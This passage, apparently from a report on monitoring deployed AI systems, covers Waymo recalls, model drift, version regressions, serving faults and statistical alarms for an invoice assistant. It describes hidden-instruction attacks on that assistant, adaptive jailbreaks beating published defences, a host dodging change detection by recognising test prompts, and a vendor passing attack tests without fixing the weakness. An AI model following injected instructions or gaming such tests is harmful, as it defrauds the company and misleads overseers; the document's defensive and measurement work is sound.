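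Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles by updating their software, and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. Eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo tightened its limits on freeway driving on 6 November, but three more cars drove into a construction zone on 9 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the company's later filings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". It also cited a car that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports the department's complaint that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over those in May.

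Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in other states and filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The other followed a collision in May, in which a car stopped at a police officer's signal, drove on after crossing traffic blocked its view of the officer, and hit another vehicle. Waymo had completed that repair on 6 November.

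### A good average and a failing condition

Waymo's overall safety record was very good throughout. By Waymo's count, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which is 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

The freeway failures hardly affect this figure. The human benchmark covers only surface streets, because Waymo has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. The figure also counts only crashes that injure someone, and the 11 closed-lane events in October and November caused no collisions. A car that speeds past road workers without hitting them adds to the miles driven but not to the crashes.

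Even a condition that did cause injuries could go unnoticed in such a large total. If the cars drove another million miles in a new setting where they crashed ten times as often as people do, that would add about 38 injury crashes to the existing 182 or so, and the overall reduction would only fall from 82% to 79%. Waymo also pools the results of all its software releases, since splitting them would leave too little data on each. Pooling makes the average more precise, but one bad release would barely change it.

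An average over cities can hide a problem in the same way. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers. But in Austin, Waymo's rate was higher than the human one, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's own data to June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two Austin results cover different years and kinds of crash, so both could be correct.

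Raw counts can also make a system look less safe while its crash rate is improving. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road, while crashes per million miles were falling.

The freeway ban is reasonable even if the cars are much safer than human drivers overall, because road workers face a danger that the average doesn't measure. The ban may also have a downside, since some riders will travel the same freeways with human drivers instead. We can't tell from Waymo's published comparison whether its cars or human drivers are safer there.

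### When the right answer changes

Sometimes the inputs stay the same but the right answers change, which engineers call concept drift. If a country raises its sales tax from 19% to 21% on a Monday, an invoice that charges 19% is correct the Friday before but wrong that Monday. A model trained on last year's invoices will still accept the 19% rate.

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, looked for gradual changes in performance. They chose 32 datasets without sudden jumps, covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. They trained four standard types of model on one year of data and tested them on later data, repeating this for 20,000 randomly chosen combinations of start date and model age. To measure the change, they divided each model's squared error at that age by its squared error when new.

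Performance got worse with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. Some models declined gradually. One neural network was accurate for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a linear model stayed accurate on the same data. In other cases the median error remained small but the spread of errors grew, so monitoring only the median would have missed the change.

The study also found some evidence that the relation between patients' characteristics and their waiting times may change over time. When the researchers trained a linear model of hospital waiting times on different three-month periods, a patient's age and gender sometimes raised the predicted wait, sometimes lowered it and sometimes had no effect. This could reflect a real change in how the hospital worked, but it could also be noise, since three months is a short period.

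A frozen model's error can rise only if the inputs or the right answers change. It is therefore misleading for Vela and colleagues to argue that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which drift in the data can trigger but not fully explain. Their experiment does show that changes too gradual to alarm anyone can still ruin some models. A random forest, one of the four model types tested, predicts by averaging values from its training data, so it can never predict a value above the highest one in that data. If a share that peaked at $100 in the training year climbs slowly to $120, the forest's forecasts stay at or below $100.

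Some of the measured ageing may also be an effect of scale. If a share price doubles and the model's percentage error stays the same, its squared error quadruples.

A more recent test in *Dyport*, a benchmark for models that generate biomedical hypotheses, had similar results. Models trained on data up to 2015 were evaluated on each year from 2016 to 2022, and all of them performed gradually worse on later years. None of these experiments tested a chatbot, but a language model's training data also end at some date, and the rules for paying invoices keep changing after that.

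### A new version of the model

A vendor can also replace the model. The new version may perform better on average but fail on some cases that the old one handled correctly. Engineers call these failures regressions.

In 2023 OpenAI offered a March and a June version of both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so outsiders could ask each version the same questions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared them on eight tasks. One task was to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime or composite, with 500 of each kind. Another was to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.

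| Correct answers | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting happy numbers | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |

On the prime test, GPT-4 got much worse while GPT-3.5 improved. The prompts told the models to reason step by step, but in June GPT-4 mostly ignored this instruction, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. It called nearly every number composite. The paper reports the share as 99.7%, but its two component figures sum to 98.7%, which also fits GPT-4's June accuracy of 51.1%.

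Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in 2023 that such a test shows changed behaviour, not lost ability. The paper's first version had used only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The balanced set removed that flaw, and the March version's 84% shows that it could tell primes from composites. The objection still applies to the June version, because a model's answers reveal little about whether it could do the arithmetic if it says "composite" without working anything out. Such a model's score also depends on the mix of questions. Only about 11% of the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, so always answering "composite" would be right about 89% of the time on a random sample from that range.

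The distinction matters for repairs because a new prompt may restore a behaviour but can't restore a lost ability. It matters less to a company that had built its software around the old prompt, because its failure rate went up either way.

Changes this large may also be unusual. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks daily and monthly, and Chen and colleagues note that most of the shifts it found were below 5%. They chose their own tasks to show that large changes happen, not to estimate how often.

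Waymo's school bus recall shows how hard it can be to identify a regression. In December 2025 the company recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because cars had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The software is designed to avoid blocking buses, and it had sometimes classified the car as being in the way. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to the release of 5 November, which suggests that the August update introduced the fault. But Atlanta's schools reported six cases "since May", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If some of those cases came before 20 August, either the fault is older than the update or the early cases had another cause.

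The repair, itself a new version, may not have worked. NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo said in response that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the repair worked, because a citation requires a witness and schools were on holiday for part of that time.

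### The same model on different servers

A hosted model's answers can get worse while its weights stay the same. The weights determine the model's calculations in principle, but other software controls which server handles a request, how precisely the chips do the arithmetic, and how each word is picked from the model's probabilities.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults of this kind, which overlapped in August and early September 2025.

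1. **Routing.** From 5 August, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load sent many more to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
2. **Corrupted output.** On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use Google's TPU chips. They occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context, so an English answer could suddenly contain Thai or Chinese characters.
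3. **A compiler bug.** The chips used a quick, approximate method to find the most probable next words. For some workloads, a hidden bug made this method return completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024, meant for a related rounding problem, had been masking the bug. In late August engineers fixed the rounding and removed the workaround, which exposed the bug.

The compiler bug was especially hard to find because whether it appeared depended on unrelated things, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

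The routing fault also affected users unequally, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted, and some had many. With a failure rate of 0.8%, a few users could therefore have constant trouble while most have almost none.

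Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still pass a test. The company also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Suppose, for illustration, that a model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 60% when requests are misrouted. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average falls by only 0.16 percentage points. A tester would need about 250,000 questions for that drop to be twice the standard error, even if the normal score were known exactly. If 16% of requests are misrouted, the average falls by 3.2 points, and about 625 questions would be enough. But the tester would have to send them through the same routing as customers' requests, during the hours when the fault was at its worst.

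User complaints came earlier, in early August, but were hard to interpret because they looked like the usual variation in feedback. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to a single cause. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with the load change, which had seemed routine. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method for finding the most probable words and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

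Many companies host models with published weights, and each can run them differently. A host may, for example, store the weights with fewer digits to save money, or retrain the model slightly. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested statistically whether answers from commercial hosts of four of Meta's Llama models could have come from the same source as answers from the published weights. In the summer of 2024, 11 of the 31 services they tested gave detectably different answers.

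The audit could have missed some altered models, since in trials on deliberate alterations the test typically caught about 77% with ten answers per prompt. A detectable difference also doesn't necessarily mean a worse answer. Still, a buyer can't assume that a test of the published weights applies to a hosted copy. This matters for security as well as accuracy, because one host may filter harmful requests before they reach the model and another may not.

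### Attackers who learn

A system can become more vulnerable even if its code, weights and hardware stay the same, because attackers can learn which attacks work and use them more often.

In the invented test of the invoice assistant, four of 200 hidden instructions succeeded. This could mean that every text has a 2% chance each time, or that four texts always work and the other 196 never do. In the first case, copying a successful text gives an attacker no advantage. In the second, a dishonest supplier who finds one of the four can sell it to others. If half of the month's 100 hostile invoices carry it and the rest still succeed 2% of the time, 51 attacks will succeed instead of two. Without a clerk's checks, the expected loss rises from €10,000 to €255,000 a month, while the error rate on honest invoices does not change. The company can tell which case applies by running the four successful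 texts again several times.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much attackers can gain by adapting to a defence. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. They designed attacks for each defence using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, and these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

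The experiment compares weak attacks with strong ones and doesn't follow one product over time, so it can't be used to predict how quickly criminals would make the same progress. The researchers also had more skill and computing power than most attackers. But the defences were the same ones that had earlier looked almost unbreakable, so the increase was due entirely to stronger attacks.

Attackers can also learn from other systems, as entrants in Gray Swan's competition could by reusing attacks across models. A supplier could practise on a similar assistant elsewhere, and the invoice company would see no failed attempts before the successful one.

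Cheaper attacks have a similar effect. If the price per attempt halved, FAR.AI's estimated cost of finding a jailbreak would also halve, even if the model stayed the same.

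## Detecting change in use and re-testing after updates

Test results for the hypothetical invoice assistant go out of date when the model, its inputs or its attackers change, and the company may not notice. For example, a vendor can replace the model, or suppliers can start sending photographs, without telling the company. The company therefore needs to monitor for changes made by others and re-test after each change it makes itself.

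### From log to response

To monitor the assistant, the company should first log each invoice as it arrived, the purchase order the assistant looked up, the decision, and the versions of the model, prompt and settings. Without the version numbers, nobody can check later whether a rise in errors began with an update.

Next, someone has to find out which decisions were wrong. Suppose the company picks 500 of the month's 10,000 invoices at random, and a clerk judges whether each one should have been paid. The clerk shouldn't see the assistant's decision, because people may look less carefully at an invoice already marked "approved". At two minutes and €1.50 per invoice, this audit costs €750 a month. If clerks already check the 2,000 invoices above €1,000, those checks also show which decisions were wrong, but only for large invoices.

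Some labels come late. If the assistant approved an invoice for goods that never arrived, the company may learn of the error only when the warehouse complains a month later. Until then the invoice counts as correct, so the latest error rate looks too low. The company can avoid this by waiting a month before it counts any invoice, but then every alarm comes a month later.

The company combines the labels into a statistic and responds if it crosses an alarm threshold. For example, clerks could check every invoice until someone finds the cause of the alarm, or the company could go back to the previous version. The company should choose the threshold and the response before monitoring starts, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results.

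### Inputs, outputs, errors and fixed tests

| What the company watches | What this detects | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as the share of photographs | New kinds of invoice, quickly and without labels | A new tax rate, or a change to the model |
| Outputs, such as the share of invoices approved | Large breakdowns, such as garbled text | Small rises in the error rate |
| Errors found in a random audit | A higher failure probability, whatever the cause | Small rises, for months; errors the clerk overlooks |
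| A fixed test set, run on a schedule | Changes to the model, prompt or servers | New kinds of invoice and new attacks |

Suppose the assistant normally approves 90% of invoices. If wrong approvals rise from 0.1% to 0.3% of all invoices, the approval rate rises to 90.2%. That increase is hard to distinguish from chance, which typically moves the monthly figure by about 0.3 percentage points. Output checks work better for failures with an obvious symptom. Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process after some of its servers put Thai characters into English answers.

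Input monitors have the opposite problem, because they also react to harmless changes. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) took a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on blurred, scribbled-on and shifted ones. Only the shifted digits consistently raised the error rate beyond the set tolerance, although people would probably find them the easiest to read. An input monitor could have raised an alarm for all three.

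A fixed test can be very cheap if it only has to detect that a model has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 hosted models and recorded the probabilities of the first word fragment of the answer. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Checking a model hourly would cost about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. Two hosts replied that they couldn't share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly. The researchers had no independent record of changes, so they can't say how many of the 37 were real or how many they missed.

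Only 23% of the hosted models they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for such models, provide these probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a later method that needs only the answers. They look for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to begin the answer, so that repeated runs give both. Even a tiny change to the model can then make one of the words stop appearing. They monitored 53 hosted models for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A host's public changelog confirmed that one of these occurred when the host redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

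Both methods detect that a model has changed, but not whether it got worse, so an alarm gives the invoice company a reason to run a proper accuracy test. A host could also evade detection by recognising the test prompts and answering them from the old model, though the 2025 paper argues that this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere.

### Why repeated tests cause false alarms

If the company runs an ordinary significance test at the 5% level every month on fresh data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²), compared with 5% for a single test. The risk grows more slowly if the company tests all the accumulated data each month, because successive tests share most of their data. With normally distributed data, the chance of a false alarm is about 14% after five evenly spaced tests and about 25% after 20, and a false alarm is eventually certain if testing continues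 indefinitely.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this effect in systems where a language model scores another model's answers. The usual practice is to repeat a test at the 5% significance level on the most recent scores after every new observation. When nothing had changed, this raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another. When Li introduced a change, the test often raised the alarm before the change happened.

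The company could divide the 5% among all its planned tests, but this would make each test much less sensitive. A better solution is a statistic designed for continuous checking.

### A cumulative-sum alarm

The best-known method of this kind is the cumulative-sum alarm, which E. S. Page published in 1954. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, give the algorithm. The company chooses a normal failure rate p₀ and a higher rate p₁ that it wants to detect. It starts a score S at zero and updates it after each labelled case:

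S ← max(0, S + z)

z = ln(p₁ / p₀) if the system failed

z = ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)) if it didn't

z is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is at the higher rate than at the normal one. The company raises an alarm when S reaches ln A, where A is the threshold.

For a normal rate of 0.1% and a higher rate of 0.3%, each wrong approval adds 1.10 to the score S and each correct decision subtracts 0.002. A threshold of 20 means S must reach 3.00. Starting from zero, the third wrong approval triggers the alarm if it comes within about 150 audited invoices of the first. If it comes later, a fourth can trigger the alarm within about 700 invoices of the first.

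The max in the formula stops the score from falling below zero. Without it, the score would keep falling while the assistant worked well. After 5,000 audited invoices at the normal rate, the score would average about −4.5, and after a change it would take about 3,500 more invoices to get back to zero.

Without the reset, the chance that an unchanged assistant ever triggers the alarm is at most 1/A, or 5%. The reset makes a false alarm certain eventually, so the company needs to know the average time until one occurs. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a general lower bound on this average, which is only 20 cases for this threshold. An exact calculation for the invoice example gives about 27,000 audited invoices, or four and a half years at 500 a month.

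### How long the invoice alarm takes

The time to a true alarm depends on how much evidence each case provides. On average, once the rate has risen, a case adds this much to the score:

D = p₁ · ln(p₁ / p₀) + (1 − p₁) · ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))

cases to alarm ≈ ln A / D

For the invoice assistant, D is about 0.0013, so the alarm needs about 3.00 / 0.0013, or 2,300 labelled cases. At 500 cases a month, that takes over four months, during which the assistant makes about 90 more wrong approvals than usual. The formula is a rule of thumb, and the exact average is about 1,900 cases with the reset and 2,600 without it.

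A different statistic can't shorten the delay much, because when both rates are known exactly, the cumulative-sum alarm already has the shortest worst-case delay of any method with the same average time between false alarms. The delay is long because failures are rare. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same theory to detecting where in a text a language model starts making things up. In that setting, each word fragment provides about 3.5 units of evidence, over 2,000 times as much as an audited invoice, so in theory a change can be detected almost at once.

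The company has three main ways to speed up the alarm:

| Audit plan | Labelled cases to alarm | Time to alarm | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random invoices a month, threshold 20 | 2,300 | 4.6 months | 4.5 years |
| 2,000 random invoices a month, threshold 20 | 2,300 | 5 weeks | 14 months |
| 500 random invoices a month, threshold 5 | 1,240 | 2.5 months | 9 months |
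| 500 photographed invoices a month, threshold 200 | 260 | 16 days | 4.8 years |

Auditing 2,000 invoices a month costs €3,000 instead of €750. It also brings false alarms sooner, because their frequency depends on the number of invoices audited, not on how much time has passed. A lower threshold needs no extra labels but gives more false alarms, so it suits cases where responding to an alarm is cheap. The company could double its audit when the ratio reaches 5 and have clerks check every invoice only when it reaches 20.

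Targeted sampling helps most if the company guesses correctly where errors will rise. The last row assumes that photographs make up 10% of invoices and normally account for half of the errors, which gives them an error rate of 0.5%. If the whole increase comes from photographs, their rate rises to 2.5%, which is much easier to detect. But a company that audits only photographs will miss problems with digital invoices. It could divide the audit between the two and keep a separate score for each.

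Li's experiments support scoring each topic separately. When quality dropped in only one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, even when a strong judge model scored 30% of the answers. Separate monitors for each topic detected the drop with the same amount of scoring.

The alarm also depends on the company's choice of p₁. If the rate rises only to 0.2%, an alarm designed for 0.3% takes about 4,200 cases, or more than eight months, to go off. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) calls it extremely oversimplified to assume that the distributions are known exactly, and develops a detector that doesn't need that assumption.

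### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of confidence bounds, one calculated after each new case, that are all correct at once with a stated probability. The company can therefore check the bounds as often as it likes, and it doesn't have to say in advance how large a rise it expects.

One way to construct a confidence sequence is to imagine gamblers. For each possible failure rate r, a gambler with €1 bets that the true rate is higher than r. After each case, the gambler's money is multiplied by:

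1 + λ(x − r)

Here x is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler may choose based on past results. If the true rate is r or lower, the bets aren't favourable, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching €20. When a gambler reaches €20, the company rules out that gambler's rate. The lower bound is the lowest rate it hasn't ruled out.

The likelihood-ratio alarm without resets is equivalent to one such gambler's strategy. With r at 0.1% and λ at 2.002, the money triples after each wrong approval and shrinks by 0.2% after each correct decision, as the ratio does. A gambler who doesn't know the new rate can split the €1 equally among four bets, designed for 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.5% and 1%. The total reaches €20 no later than when the bet designed for the actual rate has grown 80-fold, from €0.25 to €20. For a rise to 0.3%, the rule of thumb puts this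 at about 3,400 labelled cases, compared with 2,300 if the whole €1 were on the 0.3% bet.

Podkopaev and Ramdas turn a confidence sequence into an alarm:

1. From test results before release, calculate an upper bound on the normal failure rate.
2. Choose a tolerance, meaning a rise too small to act on.
3. After each new label, update the lower bound on the failure rate in use.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

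If each bound has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. Labels may arrive late or in batches. One version of the method also works when the failure rate drifts gradually, but it then estimates the average rate since monitoring began. For example, if 5,000 audited invoices with a 0.1% failure rate are followed by 2,300 with a 0.3% rate, the average is still only 0.16%. The company can start a new test at regular intervals to avoid averaging recent failures with old successes, but false alarms will then eventually occur, as with the cumulative sum.

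The test before release also has to be large enough to measure the normal error rate precisely. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, 1,000 test cases left an uncertainty of about 2.5 percentage points in that rate. This was small enough to detect a rise of five points, but not one of 0.2 points.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also treats monitoring as a sequential test for harmful shifts. Li combines such a test with two judge models. A cheap judge scores every answer, and an expensive one scores a sample to correct the cheap judge's errors. This method caught some declines in a single topic at about a third of the cost of having the expensive judge score every answer.

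### When the judge changes

A further problem for a company that uses a language model as the judge is that an update to the judge can look like a change in the product. Li's solution is to keep a set of answers with fixed human scores and have the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. Since the answers and human scores stay the same, if the gap between the human and judge scores changes, the judge must have changed.

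Li tested this on 1,200-answer sequences, with 200 fixed answers and one re-scoring for every five new answers. Replacing the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised most scores slightly. The method detected this change in all 60 runs with assistant answers and 50 of 60 with summaries, typically after about 500 new answers. It never attributed the change to the product, but that error was unlikely in this test because the product monitor reacts only to falling scores.

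A second experiment was harder because it gave the judge a stricter prompt, which lowered most scores. The method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs with assistant answers and in all 120 with summaries. In half of these runs the product had also got worse. The method is designed to report only the change in the judge in such cases, so a company would have to correct the judge and then test the product again.

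The method's accuracy depends on the number of fixed answers. In a test with 50 fixed answers and one re-scoring for every 20 new answers, the method wrongly attributed an artificial drop in scores to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

### Watching for attacks

A random audit is a poor way to find attacks. At a rate of two successful attacks per month among 10,000 invoices, a monthly audit of 500 would include one about every ten months. The company needs a detector that checks every invoice, for example by searching for hidden text.

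Most of the detector's alarms will probably be false, because attacks are rare. If a share h of invoices is hostile, and the detector flags a share s of hostile invoices and a share f of harmless ones, then:

share of alarms that are real = h·s / (h·s + (1 − h)·f)

Suppose the detector catches 90% of hostile invoices and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. In a month with 10,000 invoices, 100 of them hostile, it raises 288 alarms, of which 90 are real. If only ten are hostile, it raises about 209 alarms, of which nine are real. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, but clerks who find one real attack in every 23 alarms may stop looking carefully.

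The same problem affects monitors that stop an AI system in the middle of a task. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which a second model scores each step, and a likelihood ratio compares the scores so far with those of successful and failed runs. If the alarm threshold is 20, the method stops at most 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, but that could still mean stopping nearly 500 good invoices a month to catch ten wrong approvals. The limit holds only if the company knows how scores behave in both kinds of run. If it estimates this from a sample, the guarantee is weaker.

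Attackers can also learn to avoid a detector. If alarms fall from 90 a month to 20, attackers may have given up, or they may have found wording that the detector misses. The company can distinguish these two cases by planting its own attacks among the real invoices, with the payments blocked. If the detector catches 45 of 50 planted attacks, its true detection rate for attacks of that kind is between about 78% and 97%, at 95% confidence. The test doesn't cover attacks that nobody at the company has thought of.

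Attackers can reword the hidden text more easily than they can disguise their attempts to get money. The company can therefore watch for new bank accounts, repeated payments and invoices just under the approval limit. When it discovers a new attack, it can search the log for earlier uses of it.

Comparing outputs over time can sometimes help too. *You've Changed* (2025) reports that statistically comparing text samples can detect shifts in output caused by subtle prompt injection. This should work best when an attacker has changed something that affects many answers, such as a shared prompt. A hidden instruction in a single invoice changes too little to show up in the overall statistics.

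### Comparing two versions on the same cases

When the company plans an update, it can run the old and new versions on the same cases and count the regressions. Suppose it uses 3,000 difficult invoices from its archive, with these results:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 2,955 | 15 |
| **Old version wrong** | 5 | 25 |

The old version made 30 errors and the new one made 40 on the same 3,000 invoices. Only the 20 invoices on which they differed can show which is better, and 15 of those were regressions. If the versions were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be a repair as a regression, and the chance of 15 or more regressions would be only 2%. This is fairly strong evidence that the new version is worse. The same error counts from two separate samples of 3,000 would be weaker evidence, because an increase of ten or more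 would arise by chance about 12% of the time.

This is McNemar's test, from 1947. In its one-sided form, with b regressions and c repairs:

p-value = chance of b or more heads in b + c fair coin tosses

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) has a smaller example, in which a new method repairs eight cases, breaks one and leaves 11 unchanged. The two-sided p-value is about 4%, and the unchanged cases don't affect it. A quicker approximation works for large numbers, but *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact test when fewer than 25 cases differ.

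Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used this test to check whether cheaper ways of running a language model make it less accurate. They ran Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 benchmark questions. When they repeated the run, 1.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. On different hardware or software, up to 2.8% changed, with no significant loss of accuracy. A single case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is therefore weak evidence that the new version is worse, and the company should run such cases several times on both versions.

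Storing some of the model's intermediate results with less precision lowered accuracy by 0.79 percentage points. Pairing the answers made the loss easy to distinguish from chance (p ≈ 0.00002). Kübler and colleagues also report detecting a drop of only 0.3 points in a larger model, but this result is less secure. They combined the benchmarks in three ways, and the lowest of the three p-values was 2.5%. They counted a drop as significant if any of the three was below 5%, so the chance of a false alarm could be as high as 15%.

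They also suggest saving time by leaving out questions that always give the same result. In ten slightly randomised runs, this was true of 5,604 of the 12,032 questions in one benchmark. Leaving those out nearly halved the test and kept over 85% of the differences. This is sensible for checking small changes to the same model but risky for a completely new one, which may fail on questions that the old model always got right.

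Changing a system's prompt can matter as much as updating its model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that made its programming tool worse. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and added a prompt instruction to keep answers short. The prompt instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company withdrew the instruction four days after release. According to InfoQ (2026), the company failed to catch the three problems partly because its staff used different versions of the tool from the public.

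If the 3% means three percentage points, even one suitable test needs many tasks. Suppose the model solves 80% of tasks with the old prompt, and the two prompts give different results on 10% of all tasks. A paired test needs about 700 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Two separate samples would need about 2,300 tasks each. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the tool's prompt. It also plans longer trials and gradual releases for any change that could make the model less capable.

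### Checking whether a repair worked

Suppose the vendor repairs the invoice assistant's weakness to hidden instructions, and successful attacks fall from four in 200 to one in 200. The observed success rate has fallen by three quarters, but if the repair did nothing, a split of the five successes at least this favourable would still occur about 19% of the time. The exact 95% interval for the new rate runs from about 0.01% to 2.8%, which includes the old rate of 2%.

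Using the same 200 texts for both tests doesn't solve the problem. If the one attack that still succeeds is among the original four, the repair stopped three attacks and let in no new ones, which gives a p-value of 12.5%. If no new attacks succeed, the repair has to stop at least five for the p-value to fall below 5%.

Retrying only the four texts that worked may not show whether the repair was effective. If every text has a 2% chance of working on each try, all four would fail on a second try 92% of the time without any repair. If repeated tries always succeed on the old version and always fail on the new one, the repair has at least stopped those four texts.

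To compare the overall success rates, the company needs a larger test. The number of tries per version is approximately:

n = (1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new success rates, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To distinguish 2% from 0.5%, the company needs about 860 tries per version. On average, it would see about 17 successes before the repair and four after. If a clerk spends two minutes judging each result, the whole test takes about 57 hours.

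Even a clear result covers only the attacks in the test. A vendor could train the assistant to reject those attacks without fixing the underlying weakness. Testers should also adapt their attacks to the repaired version, as real attackers would. The company should also check that the assistant still accepts harmless invoices, because an assistant that rejected every invoice would pass the attack tests too.

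### What should trigger a re-test

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists parts of a deployed system that can drift besides its prompts: the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools, the feedback it gets from users, and its policy on refusals. For the invoice assistant, the following changes should trigger a re-test:

| Change | What to test |
|---|---|
| New model, host, prompt or setting, or an alarm from a fixed prompt | Old and new versions on the same invoices, then attacks |
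| New tool, permission or source of documents | Attacks, because the assistant can do more or reads more text from outsiders |
| New country, language or document format | A fresh random sample of the new kind of invoice |
| New tax or payment rule | The fixed test set, after clerks have corrected its labels |
| Newly published attack, or one found in the log | That attack and variations on it |
| New judge model or scoring instructions | Answers that people have already scored |
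| Higher approval limit | The expected loss, and attacks that aim for the new limit |

Some changes on this list are small and frequent, so a full test each time would be too expensive. The company could run a short paired test after every change to the prompt and keep the 860-try attack test for new models and security repairs. With 20 paired tests a year at the 5% level, it should expect about one false alarm even if no update makes the assistant worse. It can check each alarm by running both versions on new cases before going back to the old one.

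## What laws, standards and agencies require of monitoring

The invoice company chose its own audit size, alarm threshold and re-test triggers. Laws and official guidance on AI mostly leave these choices to whoever makes or uses the system. The laws and guidance differ in who must monitor, what must happen after a failure, and whether an outsider reviews the chosen numbers.

### A survey of problems

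Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, surveyed current practice for NIST. Their report, NIST AI 800-4, records problems and sets no requirements. The researchers started with 23 papers and held three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. By following citations and participants' suggestions, they ended up with 87 papers. They sorted what the papers and participants said into six kinds of monitoring, which we can illustrate with the invoice assistant:

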